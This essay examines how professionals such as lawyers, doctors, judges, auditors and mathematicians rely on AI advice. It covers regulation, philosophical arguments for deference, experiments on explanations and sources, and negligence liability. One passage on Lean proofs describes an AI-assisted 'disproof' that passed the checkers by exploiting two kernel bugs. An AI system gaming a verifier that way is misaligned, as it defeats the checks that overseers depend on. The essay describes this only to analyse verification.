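The ABA's Model Rule 2.1 explicitly requires American lawyers to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Its drafters were thinking of pressure from people, such as a client who wants good news or an insurer who is paying the bill. A chatbot has no such interest in the case, but a lawyer who passes on its advice without examining it also fails to exercise independent judgment.

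In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress made independent review a legal test for medical software. The Act exempts some *clinical decision support* software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

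The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), a non-binding guidance document that the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. A doctor could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the software on patients like hers. (Whether people who see the basis for a recommendation judge it any better is a separate question.)

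The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can qualify for exemption from device regulation, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure may be exempt, but the same software is a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical. Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. That is weak evidence. The trials with radiologists and physicians give better evidence that doctors accept wrong advice, but they did not test whether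 urgency makes this worse.

In one respect, the FDA's new guidance requires less judgment from doctors than the 2022 version. Under the earlier version, as Cooley explains, software had to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor can accept that recommendation without having to choose from a list.

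The test applies to the software's purpose, not the doctor's conduct, so the software remains exempt even if she accepts every recommendation without reading the basis. Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. Tools that read X-rays and mammograms are in this group because they analyse images. In effect, Congress accepted either of two protections: a professional who can review each recommendation, or a regulator who can review the product.

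Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also deals mainly with design. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas, including those that help judges research and apply the law. Under the same amendments, the requirements apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

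A person can have all the powers in Article 14 and never use them. The article comes closest to requiring checks with independent errors in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Under that rule, generally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

According to Williams, the New York court system's advisory committee on AI says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. This distinction is relevant to many judges. In a survey of 112 federal judges cited by Williams, more than 60% used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research.

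The line is clear enough if a judge decides a motion, lists her reasons and then asks for a draft, but less clear if she asks for a draft to see how the case comes out, because the tool then supplies both the result and the reasons. She may still make them her own by testing them, as judges do with drafts from their clerks. But writing is often part of judging. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify on paper a decision that had seemed right, and a fluent AI draft could hide that problem from them.

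Auditors have a duty of *professional scepticism*, which the international auditing standards define as an attitude that includes "a questioning mind" and a critical assessment of evidence. An auditor who has always found a company's managers honest may not settle for less persuasive evidence on that account. The standards also list automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's scepticism. (When auditors speak of "independence", they usually mean something else, chiefly having no financial ties to the client.)

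Most of these rules concern whether a professional has her own reasons, or can at least form them. Apart from the EU's rule on identification, they do not require that one judgment's errors be independent of another's, and none requires a professional to form a view before seeing the AI's.

### The argument for weighing the reasons oneself

The argument behind the rules goes roughly like this:

1. Clients, patients and courts turn to a professional for her judgment of a particular case, as well as for an answer.
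2. To judge a case is to weigh the reasons that bear on it.
3. A professional who adopts an AI's conclusion without weighing those reasons has not judged the case, even if the conclusion is right.
4. She cannot leave the judging to the AI, because it holds no licence, owes the client no duty and cannot answer for the result.
5. She must therefore weigh the reasons herself before she acts on the conclusion.

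The first premise does not hold for all professional work. A patient who has a blood test wants to know her potassium level and doesn't care whether anyone weighed reasons to get it. The fourth premise shows that a person has to answer for the result, but people often answer for work they have not redone, as a law partner does for an associate's research.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. If a doctor follows a tool because it is much more accurate than she is, she has weighed its record against her own. If that is enough, she does not need to go through the reasons for each conclusion, and doing so might even make her decisions worse.

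### The case for deference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why someone might set her own reasons aside. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he gives the example of an arbitrator who considers the reasons on each side of a dispute and makes a decision that is meant to replace them. Anyone who kept weighing those reasons alongside the decision would count them twice. Raz's *pre-emption thesis* is that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons in this way. He thought an authority normally earns this status if people act on the reasons that apply to them better by following it than by relying on their own judgment.

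Raz wrote about authority over action, such as a government's. Linda Zagzebski extended the thesis to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons on the matter. Zagzebski had human authorities in mind, but the argument from accuracy seems to apply equally well to a tool.

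Suppose a tool gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and a doctor gets 70%, with unrelated errors. In 100 cases they will disagree on 34, and the tool will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows the tool, she gets 90 right. If she sometimes overrides it but chooses when to do so no better than at random, she gets fewer right, as with Wang's 99% machine. Something like this may have happened in Goh and colleagues' trial, where GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could use it.

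Weighing the tool's answer against her own helps only when she has a strong enough reason to doubt the tool. When the two disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 that the tool is right, so she should override it only if she has noticed something at least four times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. A vague feeling that the answer is off probably would not qualify, but an allergy missing from the tool's records might. If she overrode the tool only when she saw a warning sign, and saw one in 60% of the disagreements where the tool was wrong and 5% of those where it was right, she would get about 93 right.

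Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the thesis, objects that people who have set their own reasons aside have no basis for noticing that an authority has said something outrageous. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones partly answers this objection. If someone adds up 30 numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the sum. A doctor can therefore reject an adult dose prescribed for a baby and still defer when she would have to redo the whole diagnosis to find an error.

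A professional who defers in this way still has to judge which tool to follow, on which questions, and what counts as a clear mistake. But such deference conflicts with the FDA's test, because a doctor who lets a tool's conclusion replace her own reasons is relying primarily on the tool.

### Four replies

One reply is that professionals are accountable. If a judge asks a lawyer why an argument succeeds, "the tool is usually right" is not an answer. In other settings, though, a similar answer would be respectable. A doctor might explain that she followed software which had outperformed specialists on 50,000 scans, and that nothing about the patient suggested an exception. Accountability requires her to have good reasons for what she did, and they can include the tool's record. (Liability raises further questions about what the law expects of her.)

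The risk of shared errors is a better reason for independent judgment, but it applies mainly to a profession as a whole. Suppose a tool is wrong about 4% of yes-or-no diagnoses, and doctors working alone are wrong about 12%, independently of one another. If a patient sees two doctors who both defer to the tool, both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If neither uses the tool, both will be wrong in only about 1.4%. They will also disagree in about 21% of cases, and somebody will have to find out who is right, but the disagreement at least shows that one of them is wrong. Deferring would therefore make each doctor more accurate but make a second opinion less useful. A hospital could get most of the benefit of independence by having some doctors work without the tool, so this is not a reason for every doctor to judge every case independently.

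Professionals who defer to a tool may also lose the skill they need to recognise an exception. In the colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer growths without AI after using it routinely than they had before, which is some evidence of this. Still, a doctor could keep up her skills by regularly working without the tool, as pilots practise manual landings, and follow it the rest of the time.

Clients and patients are often entitled to reasons for the advice they receive. The ABA's Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for a client to make informed decisions, and a patient choosing between surgery and drugs needs to know the arguments for each. An AI can write an explanation, but a doctor who hasn't thought the matter through may be unable to answer the patient's questions about it.

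Many of these decisions also have no single right answer. Two patients with the same tumour may reasonably make different choices because one cares more about living longer and the other about avoiding side effects. A tool might predict both outcomes better than any doctor, and the doctor could defer to it on those predictions, but accurate predictions don't determine which outcome matters more to the patient. The same is true of a judge deciding how severe a sentence should be. The argument for deference is therefore strongest for narrow factual questions on which the tool has been tested, and much weaker for the decisions that professionals and clients make using the answers.

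### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics offers an unusually pure test of whether verification is enough. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

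Nobody yet understands the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a whole. Alpöge wrote of presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language runs to about 60,000 pages.

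Even so, people had to exercise judgment to verify it. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the theorem people care about, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that does the checking?

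Software can do most of the work on the other three checks, but checking that the code states the intended theorem needs someone who understands the mathematics. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The code omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

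*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages to catch proofs that exploit a bug, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. But in July, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's official kernel and a slightly outdated version of the main outside checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), found in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof had exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

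The two checkers' errors were separate in the ordinary sense, but both checkers failed because the proof exploited errors in each. Multiplying two small error rates to estimate the chance that both checks fail is safe only if nothing is searching for inputs that defeat both. Auditors have the same reason to remain sceptical despite a good record, since a dishonest manager also looks for what the auditor will miss. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers, including two with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

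A mathematician can therefore have excellent reasons to believe *that* the Riemann Hypothesis is true without knowing *why*. She can defend her belief by citing the vetted statement and the checks, which is arguably independent judgment of the evidence for the proof, though not of its ideas. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes that mathematicians already accept many results on trust, since no researcher can personally verify them all. If the mathematician only wants to use the hypothesis in her own proof, following the argument line by line would add almost nothing to her confidence.

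Human understanding does not guarantee correctness either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, nevertheless decided to require authors to understand their papers. Their *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Every paper for the 2027 conference needs a video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible on screen, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.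 Reviewers may use language models to support their judgment but not to replace it.

STOC's stated reason for the video is that people come to a conference to learn from each other, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is no use to them. The video isn't mainly a check for errors, since the paper itself must contain every proof. STOC's reason resembles the argument that clients are entitled to reasons. The video also tests whether people have their own reasons more directly than any reliance score, because it makes them explain the work. But authors may use AI to organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording, so a well-rehearsed author could get through it with a shallow grasp of the proof. A few live questions would be harder to prepare for.

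Lawyers and doctors have nothing like Lean's kernel for most of what they decide. Even if they did, they would face a version of Buzzard's first question. A chatbot's memo on whether a tenant can break a lease might be correct in every line, but it answers the wrong question if the tenant wants to stay and pay less rent. The lawyer would have to talk to the tenant to find that out, because checking the memo would not reveal it.

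## Whether explanations, sources and forced reflection help

The FDA's test for exempt medical software assumes that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it better. Experiments give this assumption only limited support. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention, such as an explanation, made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

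Suppose a chatbot tells a lawyer that it is too late for her client to sue. If it explains that the accident happened two years ago and the time limit is three years, she may notice that the answer is wrong. If it names the section of the statute, she can look it up in a minute. But a fluent explanation may persuade her whether or not the answer is right. In terms of the checking rule, an explanation can make her more likely to find an error, make a check easier, or lower her estimate of the chance of an error without changing the actual chance.

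To tell these effects apart, researchers need to separate how people respond to correct answers from how they respond to incorrect ones. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, explanations made people accept both kinds more often, but in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, they mainly made people accept more of the correct advice.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that predicts whether there is a way through a maze and highlights the route. Finding a route may take a long search, but a person can quickly check whether a highlighted one crosses a wall. If it does, she can solve the maze herself, and if not, she can accept the AI's answer. Even an AI that is less accurate than she is can therefore help her.

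Explanations make some answers easier to check than others. If an AI highlights a route through a maze and the route crosses a wall, the user can see that the route is wrong, but another route may still exist. When the AI says there is no way through, it has no route to highlight, so the user has no route to check. A lawyer has the same problem when a chatbot tells her that no case supports her client.

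Most explanations in earlier experiments showed which words or numbers had most influenced the AI. This gives people some information about how the AI reached its answer, but little to check the answer against. If a program labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "amazing", the reader still doesn't know whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than people or the AI alone. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example,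 they judged that written reasons allow verification for trivia questions but not for logic problems.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test. It treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check.

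Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's verdict. Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow. It also fell when right answers earned more money. People valued explanations more when the mazes were hard and when the explanations were easy to follow.

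These results are about wrong answers. Checking a route through a maze is unlikely to make anyone reject a right answer, because a valid route is as easy to recognise as an invalid one. Legal arguments and diagnoses are less clear-cut, so checking them could also lead people to reject good advice.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers showed them answers generated with ChatGPT but presented as coming from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

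| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so when the AI gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, an explanation also made people more confident in their final answer and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. People who saw sources, by contrast, agreed with more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

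Sources without an explanation gave the best overall accuracy, but this depended on the AI being wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. Showing both would be better for any tool that was right more than about 57% of the time.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but when the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

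Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people missed them or accepted the answer anyway. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot this way.

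In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to consult by putting their text in the same window as the AI's answer. They asked 208 people to imagine they were about to publish verdicts on eight claims, for instance that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. Everyone could open the two documents it had used for each verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

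| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The small differences between the groups were in the same direction for right and wrong verdicts, so even if they are real, they suggest that the type of explanation affected people's willingness to use the AI without improving their ability to judge it.

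People used the evidence much more than in Kim's experiment. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Having the documents in the same window probably helped, though the task may also have seemed more serious. Explanations partly replaced the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

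People also distinguished right from wrong verdicts much better than in Kim's experiment, but the evidence may not be the reason. The study had no comparison group without evidence, and its claims were different from Kim's. People who were unsure could also choose more research without having to decide that the AI was wrong. Professionals often have that option too, and it is often the right one. Even so, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts when they could open the evidence with one click.

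### Showing radiologists the model's reasoning

Specialists might benefit more from an explanation because they know enough to criticise it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

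Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model (for the list, the first diagnosis on it):

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
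|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25% | 63% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about as often as those who saw the short answer. The reasoning looks good at exposing errors only in comparison with the list of five options, which did badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seemed complete to radiologists, so they stopped considering anything else. The model also erred on different cases in different formats, which could explain some of the gap.

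Radiologists accepted correct AI diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step reasoning behind them was wrong as when it was right. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and ignored the reasoning, or not noticed the mistake. Either way, this is a problem for a rule that relies on doctors to review the basis of a recommendation.

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. The model got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 with the short answer, and one extra right case could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for whether the model was right. But in the cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.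 Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

The model alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so by the performance definition even the radiologists who saw its reasoning did not rely on it appropriately.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can follow its advice. In their three designs, people answered before they saw the advice, waited for it, or saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations but, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also accepted correct advice less often.

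People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a law firm let its lawyers adjust their own tools, many would probably turn off the forced reflection. It helped people with a high *need for cognition* more than others, though they enjoy mental effort and may need the least encouragement to think.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three newer interventions. The study asked 400 people to answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, so even the control group had one form of cognitive forcing. The control group saw plain advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer that they should verify it, and a third saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted. The fourth saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

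When people disagreed with the advice on the LSAT questions, they responded as follows:

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

(The second column is broader than RSR, since it includes cases where the person's own answer was also wrong.)

Highlighting made people 18 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice, but also 14 points less likely to accept right advice. The drop in accepting right advice could be due to chance, but the pattern looks more like a general reluctance to accept advice than better judgement. Only the disclaimer improved both rates. It was also the only intervention that significantly raised Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice, which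 went from 1.17 to 1.62.

That result is weak evidence for disclaimers. It comes from two questions and was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons (p = 0.04), so it could easily be due to chance. None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final LSAT answers. The ratio can also be misleading. Someone who accepted 5% of wrong advice would score 2 despite rejecting 90% of right advice. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

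In the bean task, when the advice left the answer unstated, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They rejected 43% of unhelpful advice, up from 15% with plain advice, but accepted only 67% of helpful advice, down from 91%. These figures count any movement towards the advice as accepting it. People also spent much longer on the task.

After people saw the advice on the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject it than when they were right. A professional who rechecks only the answers she feels unsure about could therefore miss many of her mistakes.

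Cognitive forcing also depends on people judging their own ability realistically. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After six problems, people estimated how many they had got right.

| | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated themselves | 0.65 | 0.67 | 72% |
| Judged themselves accurately | 0.58 | 0.41 | 61% |
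| Overrated themselves | 0.27 | 0.27 | 45% |

People who overrated themselves were less likely to switch to right advice, and also less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The RSR figures are shaky because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice. He and colleagues link this to the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves. But the method partly guarantees the result. They identified overraters by comparing people's estimates with their scores on the same six problems, so anyone who turned down right advice scored lower and was more likely to count as an overrater.

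About half of the participants then took a short tutorial with four more problems, feedback and explanations of their mistakes. Afterwards they estimated their own performance more accurately. Among those who had overrated themselves, RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and RSR from 0.29 to 0.52, though neither change was significant by the paper's strict threshold. Among those who had underrated themselves, RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30.

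He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underraters feel superior to the AI. Chance is a simpler explanation, because people who do unusually well or badly on six problems tend to score closer to the average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. Overall, people who had the tutorial did no better on the second six problems than people who hadn't. Some participants also saw highlights on the phrases the AI had weighted most, but these made no significant difference either, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument.

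## When over-reliance or under-reliance is professional fault

Professionals accept some wrong answers from AI tools and reject some right ones, even when they have explanations and sources and are forced to reflect. Under the case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance, these are errors of the same kind, but neither is in itself a fault in negligence law. Courts ask whether a reasonably competent professional could have acted the same way. For doctors, the answer has traditionally depended on whether the treatment was standard, regardless of what an AI advised.

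### What negligence requires

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a *duty* of care, which follows from treating her, that the doctor *breached* that duty by falling below the standard of care, that the breach *caused* an injury, and that the injury did her real *harm*. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts compare the doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician in similar circumstances, taking account of specialty, training, setting and resources.

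Courts judge breach by what was reasonable at the time because a doctor can act only on what she could have known. If every bad outcome counted as a breach, she would in effect be insuring her patients' health, and the law would give her no guidance on how to treat them. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The rule for deciding how much AI output to check similarly compares the burden of checking with the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do.

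Accepting a wrong answer is therefore not enough for negligence. The careful doctor who missed a tumour too small to show up breached no duty, even though her patient's cancer went untreated. The lawyer who filed real cases without reading them did breach one, but her client lost nothing and so has no negligence claim. (A court can still sanction her, since that does not depend on harm to the client.)

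Jurors, however, know how the case turned out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it themselves, and it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist had any excuse for missing it.

### Eight combinations

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these principles to doctors who receive advice from an AI. In one example, a doctor must choose a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Suppose the standard dose is 900 mg, the alternative is 4,500 mg, and one is right for her while the other will injure her. The AI can recommend either dose, its advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it. The second-to-last column applies the case-by-case definition, and the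 last gives the result Price and colleagues thought likely under American law.

| AI recommends | Advice | Doctor | Patient | Reliance | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Recovers | Appropriate | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Injured | Under-reliance | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Injured | Over-reliance | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Recovers | Appropriate | No |
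| High dose | Right | Follows | Recovers | Appropriate | No |
| High dose | Right | Rejects | Injured | Under-reliance | No |
| High dose | Wrong | Follows | Injured | Over-reliance | Yes |
| High dose | Wrong | Rejects | Recovers | Appropriate | No |

The doctor over-relies in two cases and under-relies in two, and she is liable in one of each. In both cases where she is liable, she gives the high dose and it injures the patient. In the other two, she makes the same kinds of error but gives standard care. A score for appropriate reliance would not separate the cases where she is liable from those where she is not.

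Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" way for doctors to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of its value. If the doctor in the X-ray example had used the tool only to confirm her own readings, her accuracy would have stayed at 75% instead of rising to 84%.

The analysis fits treatment better than diagnosis. A dose can be standard before anyone has examined the patient, so a cautious doctor can fall back on it. There is no standard answer to whether an X-ray shows a fracture, so a radiologist cannot protect herself by choosing one. The standard of care for her concerns how carefully she looks and how she responds to a warning.

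According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected that doctors would be able to defend a departure from standard care by citing an AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice. Change has been slow. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Gerke still recommends using AI mainly for confirmation, though she thinks jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice. It also reports that in her team's focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, participants did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

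According to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. But in the same month, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, wrote that there were still not enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The table is therefore still mostly a prediction.

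### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examines how ordinary Americans judge the ovarian cancer case. About 2,000 adults each read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended the standard or the high dose and the doctor followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

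| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Error | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | Over-reliance | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, followed | Over-reliance | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | Under-reliance | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Under-reliance | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

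Higher ratings mean that people thought the decision more reasonable. The Americans in the 2020 experiment were clearly more forgiving of over-reliance than of under-reliance. They also disagreed with Price and colleagues' legal analysis of the high dose, under which a doctor is liable for the injury if they follow the AI's advice to give it, but not if they reject that advice. Participants found following the advice somewhat more reasonable.

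Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. But every version ended in harm, so the doctors who followed the AI had always followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had always rejected right advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants disapproved of going against an AI or of ignoring an answer that turned out to be correct.

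The preference for following the AI was weaker in the later American sample. When the advice was standard, the gap between following and rejecting it shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, and when the AI advised the high dose, the difference was no longer significant. The German physicians' answers are interesting because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Tacconelli and colleagues think these physicians also weighed both factors. But the physicians rated following the AI equally reasonable whichever dose it recommended, so their answers fit about as well with a simpler rule that it is reasonable to follow the hospital's AI.

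The participants in these experiments did not hear from expert witnesses. At a trial, the patient's expert would presumably criticize a doctor who gave five times the usual dose because a program recommended it. A rating of 5 out of 7 also cannot be converted into a chance of winning the case.

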